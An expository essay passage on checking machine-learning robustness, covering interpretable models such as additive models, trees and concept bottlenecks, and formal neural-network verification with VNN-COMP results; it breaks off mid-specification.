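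Combining changes makes this worse, since several together can leave an image that a person couldn't recognise either. Arif and colleagues measured how far the altered images departed from the originals using Kernel Inception Distance (KID). They compared two altered versions of the same image with equal total severity. The version with four perturbations had a KID of 0.043 and was probably still a fair test, while the version with three had a KID of 0.088 and probably was not. In other examples, recognisable and unrecognisable images had the same KID, so someone who knows the application still has to choose the cut-off.

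The other part of the objection is that the list of conditions may be incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their set of capabilities as a starting point and warn that passing their simple fairness tests shows only that a model is not unfair enough to fail them. Thams and colleagues say that a worst-case estimate can be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important changes. TestifAI explores a family of perturbations that the user supplies and does not discover new ones. It also doesn't apply to attacks that alter an image in ways that have no meaningful scale of severity.

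Testers reply that they can measure at least part of the gap. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* calls for evidence that a test environment adequately covers the real-world conditions a system may meet, and presents combination coverage as a way to find rare cases. NIST's *explainable ai* proposes the same measure to address whether training data represent the real world. If a developer's list includes fog, darkness and blur, and no test combines all three, the measure will show the omission even if nobody had thought of that combination.

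Supporters of outside testing can also point out that lists of tests can be extended. When a model fails in use, testers can add a row for that failure to a CheckList table, and other teams can then run the same tests on their own models. In the study with 18 participants, those who had the list of capabilities collectively came up with almost all of the researchers' own tests of the relevant type, plus some the researchers had not thought of. The alternatives also depend on human choices, since a mathematical proof, for example, covers only the inputs that somebody has specified.

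This reply is strong for missing combinations of known conditions, but weaker for conditions that are not on the list. Coverage is the share of listed combinations that have been tested, so it can reach 100% even when the list omits an important factor. In the crash NIST describes, tests of every four-way combination would have included the fatal one only if the developers had listed the truck's height and angle as factors. Finding an unlisted factor requires other evidence, such as failures in use or, as some researchers hope, the model's internals.

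## The case for building models from parts that can be checked separately

For some conditions, nobody can produce the cases that an outside test needs. A hospital cannot send seriously ill patients home to find out whether a model would have predicted their deaths. Some researchers therefore want developers to build models from parts that a person can read. A readable part shows how the model will treat an input even if nobody has recorded one like it.

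Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models in healthcare, criminal justice and other areas where errors do serious harm. She opposes the common alternative of using a black box, a model whose formula is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand, and explaining it afterwards. The explanation may not match what the model computes.

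*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program used across the United States to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica used an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a feature can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They claim only that a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and users may decide not to after reading it.

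How much one check covers depends on how the parts fit together, which differs between additive models, decision trees and concept bottleneck models.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature of an input its own contribution and adds the contributions up. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j),

where x_j is feature j, f_j is the curve for that feature, β₀ is a baseline and E[y] is the expected outcome. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions add up. For a risk of death this is the log-odds, so a contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A plot of f_j shows everything the model does with feature j. One check of a point on the curve therefore covers every input with that value, whatever its other features are.

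Suppose the traffic-sign classifier had this form. Its score for the correct sign starts at 4.0 and loses one penalty for each condition, and the classifier is right whenever the score stays above zero. With three levels for each of the four conditions, there are twelve penalties to read. If the largest are 0.5 for darkness, 1.2 for fog, 0.9 for blur and 0.6 for damage, the worst possible score is

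4.0 − (0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.8.

Twelve numbers are enough to show that the classifier is right under all 81 combinations, including the one that combines all four severe levels. The test set very probably lacks that combination.

But if severe fog and severe darkness interact to lower the score by another 1.0, the worst score becomes −0.2 and the classifier fails. Testing one condition at a time would give the same twelve numbers with or without this interaction. An additive model's formula shows whether it has an interaction term. A tester who measured the twelve penalties on an ordinary network would have to assume there was no interaction.

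Caruana and colleagues allow some interactions by adding terms f_ij(x_i, x_j) for selected pairs of features. A person can read each term as a heat map. Their method fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the best. Four conditions form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so including every pair term would add 54 numbers to check. Adding up the largest penalties still gives a score that the classifier can't fall below. This limit may be too pessimistic, because the largest penalty for one pair may require severe fog and the largest for another mild fog.

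### The asthma term in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a system that learned readable rules from one of the datasets found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

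Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital used the prediction that they were at lower risk to send them home, it would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The project's researchers knew ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, but they still considered it too risky for patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. They instead chose the less accurate logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line.

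A held-out test would not have exposed the problem. Its patients would have come from the same hospitals, so a model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have scored well. The records had few cases of asthma without intensive care, which was the condition the test needed to cover.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained an additive model with pair terms on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and its plot showed this. A developer can set such a term to zero or, on a doctor's advice, redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

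The plots also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care is again the cause. The original project had noticed neither pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the 1990s neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern.

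The additive model displays the main effect of every feature, so people can see the asthma pattern without suspecting it first. An outside tester could also have found the pattern by switching the asthma feature on and off and watching the predicted risk, but would have had to suspect asthma or work through all 46 features. In a black box, the effect of one feature can also differ from patient to patient.

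The heart-rate curve shows even more clearly how a model can be inspected where it has no data. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, a code for "not measured" or "assumed normal", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covered this range, where it was nearly flat. If another hospital entered a measured rate of 75, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's data. No test on the original records could have revealed this, but Caruana and colleagues found it because the plot looked odd.

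Reading a curve correctly still takes judgement, especially where data are thin. The predicted risk fell for patients over 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to mild overfitting to a few very old patients. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing such curves, reports the same age pattern in two black-box models trained on these data, where it was harder to detect. Caruana and colleagues drew error bars by training the model 100 times on resampled data, but warned that this method tends to understate uncertainty. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops better-calibrated intervals for the most popular models of this type.

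Repairing the asthma term also requires knowledge from outside the data. Setting it to zero removes asthma's effect on the prediction, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. How much higher can't be determined from the records. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the data included the intensity of treatment, a retrained model would probably show asthma by itself raising the risk. The meaning of a curve therefore depends on which other features the model has, and also on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer predicting deaths under the usual care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

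### Decision trees and sums of trees

A decision tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches a given leaf, so one check of the leaf covers all of those inputs. If a tree for road signs splits first on whether the fog is severe and then on whether the darkness is severe, the leaf for severe fog and severe darkness covers 9 of the 81 combinations. A tree with 20 leaves needs 20 checks, even if its features can take infinitely many values.

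Trees handle interactions well, since a question about darkness can be limited to foggy cases. They are less compact when effects add up. A tree that reproduced the twelve penalties exactly could need a separate leaf for nearly every combination. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees for fairly clean tables of data with complex interactions. They report that COMPAS, which could require over 130 variables, seems no more accurate than a very small tree that uses a couple.

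The most accurate tree models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. A person can read each tree but not the sum, so software has to check it. The user states a property, such as "the score stays above zero for every image with severe fog". For each tree, the software discards the leaves that no such image can reach and takes the lowest value among the rest. If these lowest values add up to more than zero, the property holds. The method is sound, meaning it never reports that a false property holds.

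Adding up each tree's lowest value may fail to confirm a true property, such as that the total is always positive. Suppose one tree gives −1 in severe fog and +2 otherwise, while another gives −0.5 without fog and +1.5 in any fog. The lowest values add up to −1.5, but no image has both severe fog and no fog. If the software checks each level of fog separately, the sums are 1.5 without fog, 3.5 in mild fog and 0.5 in severe fog, so the true minimum is 0.5.

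Verification software refines its answer in this way, by splitting the inputs into smaller regions or considering several trees together. It stops when it proves the property or finds an input that violates it. The number of leaf combinations is finite, so the search can in principle always reach an exact answer. But 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Most are contradictory, like the one in the example, and the software can discard them in bulk. For large ensembles, the exact search can still take too long, leaving the user with a sound but pessimistic limit.

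### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models and small trees need features that are individually meaningful, and the brightness of one pixel is not, so neither design suits a camera image directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the prediction into two stages. A network g first predicts concepts from an image x. Concepts are properties that people can name, such as "has a red border". A label rule f then computes the answer from the concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)).

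With ten yes-or-no concepts, the label rule has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so software can test them all and list any that produce the wrong sign. Each check covers every image for which g, the network that reads the concepts, gives those ten answers, however unusual the weather. But g itself is still opaque. If fog makes it miss the red border, even a perfect label rule will return the wrong sign, and the 1,024 checks will not detect the error.

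Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, f learns from the concepts that g predicts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ],

where L_Y measures errors in the answer y_i and L_C errors in the concepts c_ij. A small λ lets g distort the concepts to get better answers.

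The design was tested on 36,369 knee X-ray cases, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. It was also tested on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The bird model has about 5 × 10³³ possible concept settings, too many to list. But its label rule is a single linear layer, so software can find the worst case by adding up contributions, as in the additive example.

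A person can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Some developers instead use ordinary networks and write requirements for them in terms of concepts, or look for concepts after training. Koh and colleagues got about 9% of the bird concepts wrong when they tried to read them from an ordinary network, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

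### Birds on changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested what happens when a misleading cue changes. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species always had the same kind of background, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds at random. For example, a robin always shown against the sky in training might appear against a grassy plain in the test.

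| Model | Error on the ordinary photographs | Error after the backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did worse on the ordinary photographs but considerably better on the changed backgrounds. Koh and colleagues attribute the better result to concepts being shared across species. Many species have black wings, for example, so the training images showed black wings against many kinds of background, which made the background a poor guide to wing colour.

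The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half of the birds. They got about 7% of the concepts wrong (roughly eight of the 112 for each bird), about twice the rate on the ordinary photographs. The background probably influenced the opaque stage too. Koh and colleagues call the experiment a toy example and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows how much the choice of concepts matters. On a related collection of waterbird and landbird images, models relied on backgrounds when their concept lists included them. Retraining with only bird concepts raised accuracy in the worst groups by 6 to 13 percentage points. Deleting the background weights without retraining was much less reliable. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 40 points in one model, but accuracy on waterbirds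 over water fell by as much as 53 points. Removing a readable part can therefore harm a model even when the removal is easy, because the other parts were trained alongside it.

### When concept scores carry more than the concepts

The check of 1,024 settings assumes that the label rule receives only ten yes-or-no answers. In practice, g usually passes on continuous scores. Two images can both count as having a red border with scores of 0.91 and 0.97, and the label rule may have learned that the difference indicates a particular sign. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the answer reaches the label rule without being part of the named concepts.

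In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in models trained on the same bird photographs. They first trained classifiers on the concepts human annotators had recorded for each photograph. These classifiers identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common concept models exceed 70%. Only one crowd worker labelled each image, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. But the gap is large enough that the additional accuracy needs explaining.

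Some of the information a model uses can bypass its concept scores. A concept embedding model, for example, is a variant that gives the label rule a list of internal numbers for each concept as well as a score. With the usual concept labels, such a model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a linear classifier that received only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With concept labels made separately for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Checking every setting of the concept scores in such a model would miss the information in those internal numbers.

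Rounding the scores to yes or no does not solve the problem either. The usual training labels are the same for every photograph of a species, even if the legs are out of sight or the bird has unusual plumage. A network that recognises the species by any means can therefore predict all 112 concepts without detecting them in the photograph. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, so a concept accuracy of 95% on them suggests that the network is inferring some concepts from the species.

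Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone inspecting the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why.

They also built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. But when trained on species-level labels, even this model often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings or tail. It would then probably predict the wrong wing concepts for a bird with a familiar head and unfamiliar wings, which is the kind of new combination the bottleneck should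 handle. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the problem.

Independent training prevents one kind of leakage, because a label rule that has seen only true yes-or-no concepts can't learn a code hidden in the decimals. It doesn't stop a network from inferring wings from heads. Saralajew and colleagues do not regard all leakage as a defect, because some additional information may be necessary for good accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. But the 1,024 checks do not cover any such information, which is a problem for a developer who wants to rely on them.

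### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin and colleagues say there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". They argue that a developer who can read a model while building it finds faults in the data, such as the missing heart rates, and that correcting them improves accuracy. They also argue that many different models often fit a table of data almost equally well, so some of them are likely to be readable. But they accept that very small models usually lose accuracy.

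Caruana and colleagues' medical results support building models from parts that can be checked separately. Besides working with pneumonia data, they used hospital records to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
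| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On both tasks, the additive model with pair terms matched or nearly matched the black boxes. Results on other data are less favourable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares additive models with XGBoost, a widely used system of boosted trees, and introduces CALM, which lets a feature have different curves in different regions of the data. CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap to XGBoost when predicting quantities and 31% when predicting categories, so more than half of the gap typically remained.

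*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables. Additive boosting and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the two leading methods for predicting a quantity. They also found that models designed to be very small took significantly longer to train.

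Black boxes have also improved since 2021, when Rudin and colleagues wrote that neural networks generally had no advantage on tables of data. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces results from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables, where networks trained in advance on other data rank among the best methods. Some match carefully tuned boosted trees without any tuning.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes the trade-off as one between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. This fits both sets of results. Restricting the formula reduces accuracy only if the data contain patterns that the restriction excludes. In the pneumonia data, single features and ten pairs of features captured nearly all the patterns the black boxes could use. Where XGBoost is clearly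 better, much of its advantage probably comes from interactions between features, which also prevent twelve numbers from describing 81 combinations.

Comparing models' accuracy on held-out data also misses part of the benefit of being able to check parts separately. The asthma term improved the model's score on patients like those in the records, so removing it could lower measured accuracy even though it made the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

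### Too many parts to read

Models become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model had 4,456 terms and was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. Instead of presenting every term, Caruana and colleagues examined the six most important terms for each of three patients, and they say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. This makes individual predictions understandable, but someone who reads only the terms that matter for existing patients is unlikely to notice a strange curve in a range where there are no patients. Software can search all the terms for sudden jumps or ranges without data, and experts can then examine the results.

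Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks are more accurate for images, sound and text, and recommend networks with readable internal stages. A language model could have a layer of named concepts between the text and its choice of the next word. With 1,000 yes-or-no concepts, this layer would have more than 10³⁰⁰ possible settings, too many to test one by one. If a linear rule scored each word from the concepts, software could still calculate the word's highest and lowest possible scores, but the step that identifies concepts in the text would remain opaque.

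### Solutions that hold for any numbers

A language model can also write a new readable part for each problem. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) trained small models to do this for school mathematics, where changing the names or numbers in a problem often makes such models fail. A larger language model first replaces the relevant numbers with symbols. If Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, 12 becomes in0 and 2 becomes in1. The trained model then writes a solution in symbols, here out0 = in0 + in1 for Jung's age. A simple script extracts the equations, and an equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer.

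The equation stands for every version of the problem with different ages, so a teacher who confirms that it is right has checked all of them, and the solver does the arithmetic exactly. If the wording changes, the model has to write the equation again, and the earlier check doesn't cover the new one. The right equation can also change with the numbers, for example if a shop gives a discount only on orders above ten items.

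Gao and colleagues trained the models on worked solutions written in symbols, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and equations close to the correct ones. They tested the trained models on 100 problems and 50 rounds of new versions with different names and numbers. They also tested them on another set of 1,319 problems, to which they added a statement that was on topic but useless. The table compares the method with ordinary step-by-step prompting for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the strongest (7 billion).

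| Model and method | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | 1,319 original problems | Useless statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, prompting | 38.0% | 34.0% | 42.4% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 billion, AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion, prompting | 95.0% | 87.7% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| 7 billion, AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 82.3% |

With AbstRaL, changing the names and numbers in the problems had almost no effect on accuracy. However, the larger model was less accurate on the original problems with AbstRaL than with ordinary prompting. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary prompting may have benefited from the model having already seen some of those problems in training.

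Accuracy on the new versions fell only from 90.2% to 90.0% when the trained model itself replaced the outside tools. Without reinforcement learning, it fell to 78.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to write good abstractions. The solver helps with checking mainly by removing doubt about the arithmetic.

Irrelevant statements still lowered the larger model's accuracy by about seven points. To write the right equation, the model has to select the numbers that matter, and it does this inside an ordinary network. A reader can spot a wrong selection in the finished equation only by working through the problem again.

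## The case for proving performance over whole sets of inputs

Models with readable parts often still contain one opaque step, such as the network that finds concepts in an image or picks out the relevant numbers in a sentence. Tests from the outside can check that step on only a sample of inputs. But because a network is a mathematical function, software can sometimes prove that its answers stay correct over a whole set of inputs, including inputs nobody has collected.

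The user first has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the model must do on which inputs. A common one for images takes a photograph x with correct label y and a small number ε:

for every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i, f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other label k.

Here f_k(x′) is the network's score for label k. Suppose the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and ε is two steps on that scale. The specification then covers up to 5^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

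The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) recommends proving performance over whole sets of inputs as a complement to other methods. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but only formal analysis can prove it. A formal check ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the specification) or an inconclusive result.

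### Pushing a set through a network

Many verifiers use abstract interpretation. They start with a set of inputs rather than a single input, and describe the set simply, such as by a range for each pixel. For each layer of the network, they then compute a description that covers every output the layer could produce from the previous set. If every output covered by the last description meets the specification, the proof is complete.

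Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

which is always 0.5. Suppose the user wants to prove that the output is positive for every x between 0 and 1.

The simplest description is an interval. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. This range is correct, but it includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't determine the output's sign. The output could be −0.5 only if the first neuron were 0 while the second was 1. That can't happen because both neurons receive the same x, but the intervals don't capture this dependence.

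Linear bounds do, because they describe each neuron by a formula in x. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the output is x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, and the property holds.

Both methods are sound, like the one for sums of trees, so an entirely positive range proves that the output is positive. But a range that includes negative numbers may come from a real violation or from a loose description, one that includes outputs the network never produces. Loose descriptions are therefore one source of inconclusive results.

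Splitting the set makes the description tighter. When x is between 0 and 0.5, each neuron also lies between 0 and 0.5, and the interval calculation gives an output range of 0 to 1. The other half gives the same range. If the user cuts the original range into k equal parts, the calculated output range for each part is 0.5 ± 1/k, so three parts are enough to prove that the output is positive. The number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs, because cutting each of 3,072 pixel ranges in half would produce 2^3,072 parts.

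Linear bounds also become loose when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, since ReLU bends at zero. For x between −1 and 1, a verifier can enclose ReLU(x) between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

With α = 0, the verifier bounds the tiny network's output between −0.5 and 1.5, the same range as with intervals. With α = ½, the range narrows to 0 to 1. If the verifier treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases, ReLU is a straight line in each, and both cases give exactly 0.5.

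The best verifiers choose good slopes, bound the output, and split only the cases they haven't yet settled, a procedure called branch and bound. In the worst case, every neuron that can bend doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give as many combinations as the 100 trees in the earlier example. As with the trees, the software can often rule out large groups of cases at once.

### What current verifiers can solve

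Developers of this software have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered the latest competition, in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

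The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concerned very small networks with about 4,000 parameters, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to performance on larger networks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Numbers in the input that vary | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
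|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| Generating a camera image of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 95% |
| Classifying digits, house numbers and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 seconds | 84% |
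| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of varying inputs as well as the network's size. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, and the best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems.

A tool can also solve a problem by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network fails. On the digits, house numbers and small photographs, the two best tools each solved 152 problems, 127 of them by finding counterexamples. The share of problems solved also depends on which problems the designers chose. For the task with 100 classes, they removed images that a simpler method could verify, so the verifier's success rate on ordinary photographs could be higher than 80%.

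Another benchmark in the same competition uses networks trained to be easy to verify. One of them sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification stayed correct under every change of up to two steps per pixel. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the undecided share rose to 14.3%. Training for changes of up to eight steps, which are still small compared with fog, reduced ordinary accuracy to 57.2%, and the proven share was 35.5%.

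ISO/IEC says that formal methods apply to all types of neural network but can be difficult to scale. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The two vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as current language models, have at most 76,000, and their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. Many language models are more than a million times as large as these transformers. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by first working out the algorithm a network uses.

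A sound method also needs a program that carries it out correctly. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 recorded results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and the winner had one. Some benchmarks exist to catch such errors, including one with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds numbers. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that others can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck came second, and the competition recorded no incorrect results for it.

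### From pixel changes to named conditions

The set in the first example contains an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original photograph because a change of two steps per pixel is practically invisible. Fog changes many pixels by much more, and it changes them together. If a verifier allowed every pixel to change that much independently, the set would include images in which the sign had disappeared, and no classifier could pass.

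A better specification describes the condition by a few parameters and lets only those vary. Suppose a detector recognises a sign's border by checking that one pixel is brighter than its neighbour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.2, and the detector is right while the score stays positive. A very simple model of fog mixes each pixel with grey, and a brightness change adds the same amount everywhere:

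x_i(φ, b) = (1 − φ)x_i + 0.5φ + b,

where φ is the density of the fog and b the change in brightness. The score is then 0.2(1 − φ), because the grey and the brightness change cancel. For every fog density up to 0.5 and every brightness change up to 0.3 in either direction, the score is at least 0.1. This one line of algebra covers both conditions varied together, including every value between the levels a tester might choose. If the verifier instead recorded only the range of each pixel, the first could fall to 0.25 and the second rise to 0.75, and the lowest score would be −0.5. As in the tiny network, the looser description loses the fact that both numbers depend on the same cause.

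For conditions like these, developers can add the formula as a layer in front of the network and use an existing verifier on φ and b. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes one such method, Semantify-NN, for rotation, translation and colour shifts, but notes that the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful. Rotation is harder to handle than a brightness change because each pixel takes its value from different parts of the original image as the angle changes.

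One remedy is to find an upper limit on how fast a pixel's value can change. If the value can change by at most 2 units per degree, measuring it every 0.1 degrees gives its value at every angle in between to within 0.1 units. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this approach to cameras that can move in three directions and turn about three axes. It derives formulas for how the image changes with the camera's position and angle. According to the paper, verification has so far mostly dealt with limited changes to pixels, and snow and lens flare are among the more complex changes.

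Several of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involve named conditions, though none varies fog. In one, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room, and a network must still recognise the object in view. The limits are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation in either direction. At that size, covering one centimetre of movement would take 500 separate proofs, covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000, and covering all combinations of the two would take a million. The benchmark also turns each movement into independent ranges for the pixels, which loses the information that a single camera position determines them all. This probably makes the proofs harder than necessary.

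When a condition has no simple formula, researchers can train a second network to produce the changed images. Another benchmark does this for shear, which slants handwritten digits. The generating network takes a digit and a few numbers that control the slant, and the verifier checks the generator and classifier together over a range of those numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains the approach and acknowledges that the guarantee can only be as good as the generating network.

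Text needs a different kind of set because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as brightness can. One benchmark, built from questions to chatbots, starts with rewordings of each sentence that keep its meaning but change letters, words or the whole phrasing. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30. The specification covers the smallest box that contains all the versions, and the verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof also covers rewordings that nobody wrote if they fall inside the box, but it doesn't show that the language model will put a new rewording there.

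Most of these proofs are local, meaning each starts from one example. In ISO/IEC's illustration, a network must still detect the car in a particular photograph after a rotation of up to 5 degrees. According to the standard, this guarantee doesn't extend to other photographs. A global property covers all valid inputs. Such a property is easier to state when every input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where the five inputs describe the aircraft's situation and engineers can write down the valid values. No comparable list of pixel values defines all images of a stop sign.

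### Specifications written in concepts

A developer may find it easier to write a specification using concepts, such as that a truck should have wheels and not ears. Ordinary networks lack the named concepts that are built into concept bottleneck models. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) introduce a language, Conspec, for writing specifications with concepts taken from another model, CLIP.

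Mangal and colleagues divide an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a head, which turns that list into a score for each class. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, represents images and captions in the same space, so the representations of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To find the direction for "metallic", they average CLIP's representations of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

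The classifier and CLIP represent images differently, so a map has to connect them. It has the form r(z) = Mz + d, where z is the classifier's representation, M a table of weights and d a list of constants. Mangal and colleagues choose M and d to minimise the average of

‖M f_enc(x) + d − g_enc(x)‖²

over the training images, where f_enc is the classifier's encoder and g_enc is CLIP's. The strength of a concept in an image is then the cosine similarity between r(f_enc(x)) and the concept's direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

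Conspec has two basic statements. The first, con₁ > con₂, means that one concept is stronger in the image than another. The second, predict(c), means that the classifier chooses class c. Users can combine them with "not", "and" and "or". A typical specification is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears,

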